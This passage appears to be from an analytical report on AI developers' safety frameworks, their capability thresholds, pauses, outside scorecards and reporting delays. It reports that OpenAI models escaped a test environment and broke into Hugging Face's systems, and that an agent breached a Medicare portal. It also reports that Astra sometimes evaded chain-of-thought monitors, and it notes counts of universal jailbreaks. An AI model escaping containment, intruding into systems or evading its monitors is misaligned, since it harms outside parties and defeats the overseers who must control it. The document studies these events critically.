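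Hubinger has answered that the original comment described where the policy drew its lines and didn't guarantee that they would never move. Hubinger may have meant that, but most readers would understand a commitment to pause differently. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, concedes that the company misjudged how the political environment would develop, but argues that the new commitments still matter because outsiders can check more of them. Habryka objects that a company can't try out a series of firm commitments to learn which work best, because a commitment made as a trial isn't firm.

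The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants the company to carry out a senseless pause just because it said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the promise later. Both still want Anthropic to lose trust over the change, even if the decision was correct.

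In economic models of escape clauses, a promise with an exit can work well if using the exit carries a penalty. Anthropic never used its escape clause, which would have required it to acknowledge the risk from its own models. It changed the policy instead, which drew bad headlines and the distrust of close followers of the field. There is no good measure of this damage, but it was evidently small enough for the company to accept.

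Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The company's postponement of its next training run might qualify, though it is short.

### Moving the automated-research threshold

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any other:

- **October 2024:** The first version covered systems that could significantly advance AI development.
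- **March 2025:** Anthropic split it in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.
- **February 2026:** A single threshold covered a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
- **April 2026:** Anthropic offered two routes. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
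- **July 2026:** The doubling also had to be measured against the fastest progress that Anthropic had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.

The April revision clarified that the threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Some readers had taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier because research also needs computing power. But Anthropic also allowed itself to declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which makes an early declaration easier. The company said on its website that the update didn't significantly change the substance, but according to the log, the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

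This example uses invented numbers to show what changed in July. Suppose that AI capabilities improved by 10 points a year during the fastest sustained period before AI helped. Suppose also that they now improve by 13 points a year with AI's help, but would improve by only 6 without it, perhaps because chips are scarce. Under the April wording, Anthropic would compare 13 with 6 and find that the pace had more than doubled. Under the July wording, the pace would also have to reach 20, twice the earlier 10.

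Anthropic explains that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue without accelerating. The company also now requires that continued progress seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, where previously it was enough that it "could". The revised threshold fits its stated purpose, but AI could do most of a company's research without the company crossing it.

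Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models up to July 15, a week after the July version took effect. The report put those models below the threshold, though METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had crossed it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 6, 2026) concluded from METR's wider investigation and the text of the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

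Zinner compares three securities filings in which Anthropic's position changed. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

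Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark scores describe models that already exist, and a company that waits for those scores may act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expects, and it kept METR from publishing the forecasts METR had seen.

### Did the threshold still bind?

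Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious research projects on security, record and analyze all critical AI development, examine its models systematically for hidden goals, and build an internal team or system that finds more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug-bounty program. It also plans to publish its progress on all of this, subject to outside review.

Some of that work was well under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the jailbreak goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties run between April and September. The declaration therefore added less new work than the list suggests.

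It is also unclear whether the stronger duties apply yet. Outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past this threshold. But the November finding concerns expected progress, and Anthropic has said that its newest model doesn't meet the threshold. On a literal reading, the company has met the threshold but has no model that counts as highly capable. Its commitments about competitors are slightly broader, because one of them also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop".

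Before February 2026, the same finding would have had much larger consequences. The higher of the two old research thresholds also concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and Karnofsky says that declaring it crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Anthropic has since changed the threshold, but it has changed the consequences of crossing it far more.

There is some evidence that the threshold still constrained Anthropic. The company made the threshold harder to meet in July but declared it met four months later, when it could have waited for observed results. It made the declaration in a securities filing, where a false claim can bring legal liability. If Anthropic had only wanted to avoid the threshold, it would probably have said nothing or changed the wording again.

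But the declaration may not have hurt the company much. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as the company making self-improving AI its core business plan and warning that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Investors who accept that plan could see the news that AI is about to double the pace of progress as a reason to buy the shares.

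## Cases in which a threshold was reached or disputed

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its research threshold had been met, but by then meeting it no longer obliged the company to stop. The stakes were higher in four earlier cases, because the framework of the company involved called for stronger safeguards or a halt in development if a model was dangerous enough. In each case, the company itself decided whether the model was that dangerous.

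### Anthropic's stronger safeguards, May 2025

Under the version of its policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing it triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft.

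Anthropic had been able to show this for its earlier models, but not for Claude Opus 4. On May 22, 2025, it released the model with ASL-3 protections, including filters that block help with such weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. It called the step precautionary and said it hadn't determined whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

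The main objection is that Anthropic had narrowed the security part of the standard eight days earlier.

Anthropic has kept the protections, even though nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. But this was a fairly easy test of the rule, because Anthropic had described the protections in advance and largely built them, so it could turn them on without stopping the release.

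### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

A table in OpenAI's framework lists the safeguards for each threshold. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires security controls, protections against misuse before external release, and protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The protections against misalignment address the risk that the model itself might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. In a separate column on risk, OpenAI warns that a model able to get around the company's controls could compromise its handling of every other danger. The warning applies to models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

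GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In the most realistic test, which simulates attacks on a network, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the model that rating because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

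OpenAI then added protections against misuse, including trained refusals, a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, and identity checks for people who often use the riskiest features. It did not claim to have the full protections against misalignment. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact and conceded that this would be inadequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

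In the system card, OpenAI argued that it didn't need those protections yet. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

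The critics' reading fits the wording better. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the column that describes the risk. The requirement in the safeguards column has one condition, large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI's published defense is based on autonomy, not on the scale of its internal use.

OpenAI has a better argument about the purpose of the rule. The framework doesn't list misalignment safeguards for models rated High in biology or AI research, and its only stated reason for listing them under cybersecurity is the danger from an autonomous model that can escape its controls. Either side could cite a second table, on dangers OpenAI is still studying. Its row on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area. That sentence covers GPT-5.3-Codex if read alone, but in the context of its row it may cover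 only models that have long-range autonomy.

Even OpenAI's reading required establishing whether the model was autonomous, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and staff judgment, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI wrote that the model's network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of work.

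OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy because it hadn't seen enough evidence of it. Assuming cyber skills triggered safeguards that OpenAI had ready, while assuming a lack of autonomy let it avoid the misalignment safeguards that it was still building. If OpenAI had applied the same burden of proof to both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the table.

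The misuse safeguards caused much less argument, although hired testers found six complete "universal" jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on every dangerous request in a sample. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because such jailbreaks are hard to find and the company could still catch people who used them. That may be true, but the framework leaves the judgment to OpenAI. By contrast, the Midas Project could make a specific accusation about misalignment because the framework listed a safeguard that OpenAI didn't have.

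OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release, but an amendment requires a new version and, under California law, a published justification. An interpretation requires neither, and in this case it had the same effect, since the company released the model under a rule with an extra condition.

California's attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May, covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models used only internally that might circumvent oversight. A similar dispute in future may therefore depend on what "in some cases" means.

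### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

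In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a restricted test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research projects that let them execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

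Several experts thought the models had already reached the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition led to the same conclusion.

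OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review involving outside advisers and the board's safety committee. The company's later statements imply that it did not consider the threshold reached. On August 7 it wrote that it had assessed Sol as High, and on September 1 it said that a different model, Astra, was the first it was designating Critical. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the unreleased model in the July incident fell below the threshold.

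Johnston noted that it isn't clear whether the flaws the models used would satisfy the phrase "of all severity levels" in the first route. But the second route has no severity requirement, and the models had worked for days without direction. To deny that they met the second route's criteria, OpenAI would have to argue that the attack wasn't new in the relevant sense or that the target wasn't well protected. Either might be true, but the framework doesn't define "novel" or "hardened", and an outsider couldn't check without details that OpenAI had not yet published.

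The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were, now that OpenAI had a clearly autonomous model. Constantin reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to underestimating what the model could do. The critics had been right to worry about the missing safeguards, but on their reading of the table the framework might not have prevented the incident, because it required those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and the model escaped during a test.

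### Astra, August and September 2026

The Critical rule became publicly relevant a few weeks later. When OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, the company had no Critical models and hadn't decided what safeguards such models would need. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which it was still writing and putting in place.

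The timeline below combines OpenAI's announcements. Reinforcement learning, which appears several times, is training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Limited code execution, then other work case by case |
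| Two weeks, probably from late July or early August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work afterward, under stricter controls |
| August 7 | Work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | Work on Astra that did, with monitoring |
| August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs, and some training and testing of Astra |
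| August 28 | Some small experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
| September 1 | Some small experimental runs | OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and found its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Open access to Astra's most advanced cyber features | OpenAI released Astra |

OpenAI went from its first warning to release in 27 days, and from confirming Critical status to release in two.

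The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI said its safeguards had also improved. In OpenAI's simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of tests when its usual protections were off, while Astra never tried.

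OpenAI presented all this as the framework working as intended. In August it said it was following the framework's principle of strengthening safeguards as capabilities grow, and in September it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That is the framework's general test for release, but the rule for Critical models also required OpenAI to specify a Critical standard.

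### Was there a Critical standard?

On August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework, but it did not publish a revised version before it released Astra. On September 28, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wanted before large training runs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its procedures from training to release, but the company does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

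The closest thing to a Critical standard before the release is a passage in OpenAI's September 1 announcement. In it, OpenAI says that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent malicious people from using it for serious attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These aims are sensible, but they include no failure rate, required test or other criterion that Astra could have failed. OpenAI also published them in the same document that announced Astra was ready.

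OpenAI may have had a more detailed internal standard. The framework requires it to have "specified" the safeguards, not to have published them. But if private specifications count, outsiders can't tell when the halt should have ended. They can't even tell whether it should have begun, because OpenAI listed its stricter controls the day after it reached its first conclusion about Astra. If that list was the specification, the rule required a halt of less than a day.

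OpenAI's decision to keep working on Astra in August can also be defended on the ground that the halt applies to a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and until September 1 OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. On this reading, the partial pause was more than the framework required, and OpenAI had its safeguards ready by the time the rule took effect. The reading fits the text, but it would let a company avoid ever halting by keeping a model in the "cannot rule out" category while it built the safeguards, then confirming the rating once they were finished. In February, OpenAI had treated the same kind of doubt as enough reason to apply High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

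### Did the rule work?

The best evidence that the rule worked is the expense and delay that followed. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework and suggested it could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI slowed down alone, and none of its four announcements about Astra cites the clause that lets it relax safeguards when a rival is less careful. Anthropic told reporters that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

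However, it is unclear how much of the delay the rule caused. The best-known part is the two-week pause in training, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The article noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. But OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18. If it was over by then and lasted a full two weeks, it began by August 4, before OpenAI had reached any conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's September account also places it after the Hugging Face incident. That week, before the Astra announcement, a member of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

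The incident therefore probably caused the two-week pause, and only some of the later measures could be due to the rule. Even those are hard to attribute to it, because a company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has strong reasons to improve its security whether or not it has made a promise. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties.

The later measures delayed both Astra and its successors. OpenAI was holding back its large training run for future versions of Astra. The measures also delayed parts of Astra's own development and release, but OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand, so nobody outside the company can say by how much.

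The rule does seem to have had two effects. It gave OpenAI a category for what it had found and a reason to announce it within a day, while customers, officials and critics still had almost four weeks to respond. It also made the company consider security during development, whereas a framework that dealt only with release would hardly have covered an unreleased model.

There is a stronger case that OpenAI wrote its exit condition as it went. The company decided that Astra might be Critical, chose which work could continue, wrote the security requirements for that work, tested its own safeguards and declared them sufficient. It planned to work with government agencies and outside safety organizations on testing, and it told the White House about the delay, but the framework did not make the release depend on their approval. The framework's solution to this difficulty was to update the rules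 before a Critical model existed, and OpenAI had almost sixteen months to do that.

Monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, shows why a standard written in advance would have mattered. OpenAI relies partly on this monitoring as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions. That could be enough to justify the release. But a Critical standard written in 2025 might well have required monitoring that a model couldn't evade, and OpenAI would then have had to fix the problem or openly change the standard. Without such a standard, OpenAI could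 weigh the weakness against Astra's other improvements and go ahead with the release.

The framework made OpenAI slow down and explain itself, but it didn't determine when the company could speed up again. Anthropic's policy worked better in May 2025 because it described the required safeguards before the model arrived. Anthropic adjusted one of them at the last minute, but observers could at least compare the old wording with the new.

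### The second pause and the planned rewrite

OpenAI stopped work again less than three weeks after releasing Astra. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It disclosed the incident on September 25 and said it wouldn't restart the affected training run, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

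OpenAI paused because something had gone wrong, as it also did after the Hugging Face incident, and not because a model had reached a capability threshold. An incident is a cruder trigger than a threshold, since the damage may already have happened, but it is harder to dispute. In July, nobody disputed that a model had escaped, even though experts and OpenAI could disagree about whether it was Critical.

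The guidelines OpenAI published on September 28 would build on this. Training should pause automatically if staff don't respond in time to a high-priority alert, 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Before a large run starts or continues, the team must write a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe, and a colleague from outside the team must look for flaws in it and write a report. Each of the senior reviewers, who include the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run.

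The veto would be a considerable change from the 2025 framework, which lets OpenAI's leadership act without its advisory committee. One worried executive could stop a training run, and the others would have to persuade that person instead of outvoting them. The automatic pause also removes some discretion, since it takes effect unless someone responds. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company says the guidelines are early and that it expects to change them. The guidelines cover training and don't specify what a Critical model would need before release.

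If OpenAI puts these rules into the revised framework, it will have a better procedure for the next dangerous model than it had for Astra. The revision would also need to include the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI would need to publish the revision before knowing how that model scores.

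## Outside scoring and delays in reporting

The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on documents that OpenAI had published. Most outside checks on AI pledges also depend on company disclosures, so researchers must wait for those disclosures and can grade only what they contain.

### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most direct attempt to measure whether companies kept their commitments. The researchers turned the 2023 commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on their public record. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of about 50%. Apple joined the commitments a year after the first companies, so it had less time to act on them. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon,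 the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. Secrecy about security is often sensible, but a company that keeps its excellent security secret would get the same mark as one with poor security.

The researchers also found that the commitments were often too vague to establish what a company had to do. They had to decide what each commitment required before scoring it, so another team could reasonably have ranked the companies differently. They mainly blame the design of the scheme, which included no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

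Even a perfect score would show little about dangerous models, because the commitments never required a company to hold one back.

### Grading the frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to track in one respect, because each signatory had to publish a framework by a fixed date. METR's December 2025 list of companies with frameworks can serve as a simple tracker and is hard to dispute, but it doesn't distinguish thorough frameworks from thin ones. xAI, for instance, published a document in time for the February 2025 summit, but it was a draft that applied only to unspecified future models.

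In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators in total. They included only a sample grading to show how the rubric would work. They hoped that governments, academics and civil society would use it, and that comparisons would lead companies to compete to improve their frameworks.

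The most detailed rating so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capability at which it would pause development.

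That last finding and METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development probably measure different things, which would explain the apparent conflict between them. A framework can say that the company will halt if its safeguards are inadequate without naming the capability that would make them inadequate.

The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and have regulators who can shut them down. The rating also covers only published documents, and a company may manage its risks better or worse than its framework suggests. Ratings go out of date quickly too, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than three months after this one appeared.

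*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) looks at one framework more closely and gives no score. The paper uses affordance analysis, which sorts a document's terms by how strongly they steer behavior, from demanding an action to requesting, encouraging or merely allowing it. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands tests for none. It doesn't guarantee the staff, time or independence that the tests would need. It allows the chief executive to decide alone to deploy dangerous models, especially if other developers have deployed such models, and it requests but does not demand oversight by the board's safety committee.

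Some of the paper's criticism goes too far. It calls the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but the same is true of any policy, and of most laws, until someone enforces them. It also cites the release of OpenAI's o1 model with a "Medium" rating for persuasion as an example of risky behavior, but OpenAI made that decision under the previous framework, and the 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion.

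The central claim has held up better, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. But OpenAI has done things its framework didn't strictly guarantee, such as slowing its work on Astra. A framework can influence a company without guaranteeing anything, but outsiders can't rely on it.

### The AI Safety Index

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, is the latest edition of the best-known scorecard, which covers much more than frameworks. A panel of experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. The institute is an advocacy group that has campaigned for slower AI development, but outside reviewers assign the grades.

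No company did better than a C+. Future of Life Institute and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) give these results for the top three:

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
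| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta climbed from sixth to fourth. In the previous edition, as Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported, Meta had been among the companies with some of the worst grades.

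*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. They could still rank highest because the other five mostly promised less to begin with, and their ranking shows how little a single promise affects the total score.

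The simple average of Anthropic's six domain grades is 2.55, fairly close to its official 2.66, so the domains seem to count about equally. With equal weights, if Anthropic withdrew its framework altogether and its grade in that domain fell from a B- to an F, its overall score would drop by only 0.45 and it would still rank second of the nine.

A broad index helps readers compare how seriously companies take safety in general. For questions about pledges, the grade for safety frameworks is more useful than the overall grade. eWeek points out that neither grade certifies how safely a company's models perform in use.

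### What a score can miss

Outside scorers can't account for problems they don't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August Risk Report. Anyone who graded the company's safeguards in the meantime relied on a description that was partly wrong. The gap is also an exception to Anthropic's record of keeping its ASL-3 protections in place.

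Scoring also works poorly for comparing a clear, weak promise with a vague, strong one. Suppose a company promises to run a particular biology test before each release and publish the result within 30 days, and does so every time. It would score 100% in a study of compliance, even if it released a model that the test had shown to be dangerous, because it never promised to act on the result.

Company B promises to "prevent any serious increase in biological risk". It spends heavily on safeguards and sometimes delays a model. The same study might give it 50%, since nobody outside the company can tell whether an increase was serious or whether the company prevented it. If the researchers graded how ambitious the wording was instead, Company B would score higher, but so would a Company C that copied the sentence and did nothing.

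Outside scorers could avoid some of this problem by giving separate grades for what a pledge requires, how clearly it states those requirements and whether the company complied. Combining the grades into one number would bring the problem back. Grading a company against its earlier promises as well as its current ones would also help, because otherwise a company that can't keep a promise can restore its compliance score by deleting it.

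### How long outsiders waited

The table gives the gap between an event and its disclosure in eight cases. It includes two quick disclosures by OpenAI for comparison.

| Event | Date | Disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model | March 25, 2025 | Model card, April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | No end date |
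| xAI's own deadline for its final framework | May 10, 2025 | Framework, August 20, 2025 | 102 days |
| xAI releases Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Model card, August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's filters don't run on contractor chats | May 2025 to April 2026 | Risk Report, August 14, 2026 | About 15 months from the start, 4 from the end |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | Australian government learns of it in September 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
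| OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | August 6, 2026 | Public statement, August 7, 2026 | 1 day |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September 20, 2026 | Public statement, September 25, 2026 | 5 days |

The two companies that released models without a report in spring 2025 both justified this by how they classified the models. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published one earlier, but the card didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate system card.

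OpenAI's reason is better than Google's. A model that is less capable than others already on sale may add little risk, and the White House commitments arguably didn't cover it. But OpenAI decides which models count as frontier, and outsiders can't check that decision without test results. Calling a model experimental, as Google did, doesn't change what the public can do with it.

xAI does not appear to have explained why its framework was late. It had set the May deadline itself, after publishing its draft in February, and it released Grok 4 two months after missing it. The final framework and the Grok 4 model card carry the same date, so for six weeks people could use xAI's most capable model with neither document in force.

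Late reporting of an incident, such as the one in the Medicare case, can do more harm than a late model card, because the victim can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. *Information Age*, an Australian technology magazine, reported in November 2026 that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's law allows 15 days from discovery to report the incidents it covers.

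The date of discovery matters because a reporting lag has two parts, the time a company takes to notice something and the time it then takes to tell anyone. If OpenAI noticed the breach in June, it kept quiet for months. If it noticed in September, it may have reported promptly, but its monitoring had failed. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's filters. Requiring companies to disclose when they discovered an event as well as when it happened would add almost no burden and would show which part of the lag needs fixing.

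The two short gaps show that a company can disclose bad news within days when it wants to. In both cases OpenAI had paused or restricted some of its work, so it also had something reassuring to announce.

### Anthropic's reporting schedule

Anthropic has the most detailed public timetable. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its models and conduct up to a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report came out on August 14 and covered events up to July 15, the full 30 days earlier.

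Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 because it wants these reports to be more thorough than system cards, and because it found it hard to add very recent changes at short notice. That is a reasonable trade-off, but it lengthens the maximum delay. Something that happened on July 16 could go unreported for seven months, until the next report is due in mid-February 2027.

Anthropic must report sooner in two cases. When it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days from "determining" that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic makes both judgments itself. Because the 30 days begin only when it reaches the second, it can use a model internally for any length of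 time before then without missing the deadline.

Companies also make more progress between reports as AI development speeds up. If the pace doubles, a company makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year.

Anthropic may redact a report for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level".

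Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the reports would be worth much but has changed his mind. The August report is 186 pages long and reveals a lot that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. Besides disclosing the filter problem, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and revealed an unreleased model that it has no plans to sell. Mowshowitz's approval depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which outside review is supposed to check.

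Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Otherwise a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. In a compulsory review, outsiders see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they give an opinion on whether the public redactions are justified. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, so any one reviewer might not see the whole argument.

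The condition about the threshold is circular. A review becomes automatic only after Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, but that conclusion is one of the things an outside reviewer would most usefully check. The August report put Anthropic's models below the threshold, so the policy didn't automatically require a review. Anthropic arranged one anyway, and METR disagreed with the company about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

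### What METR found

In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. METR (2026) used additional non-public material to examine the section where Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR also wrote an updated version of the review, but recommends the original because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

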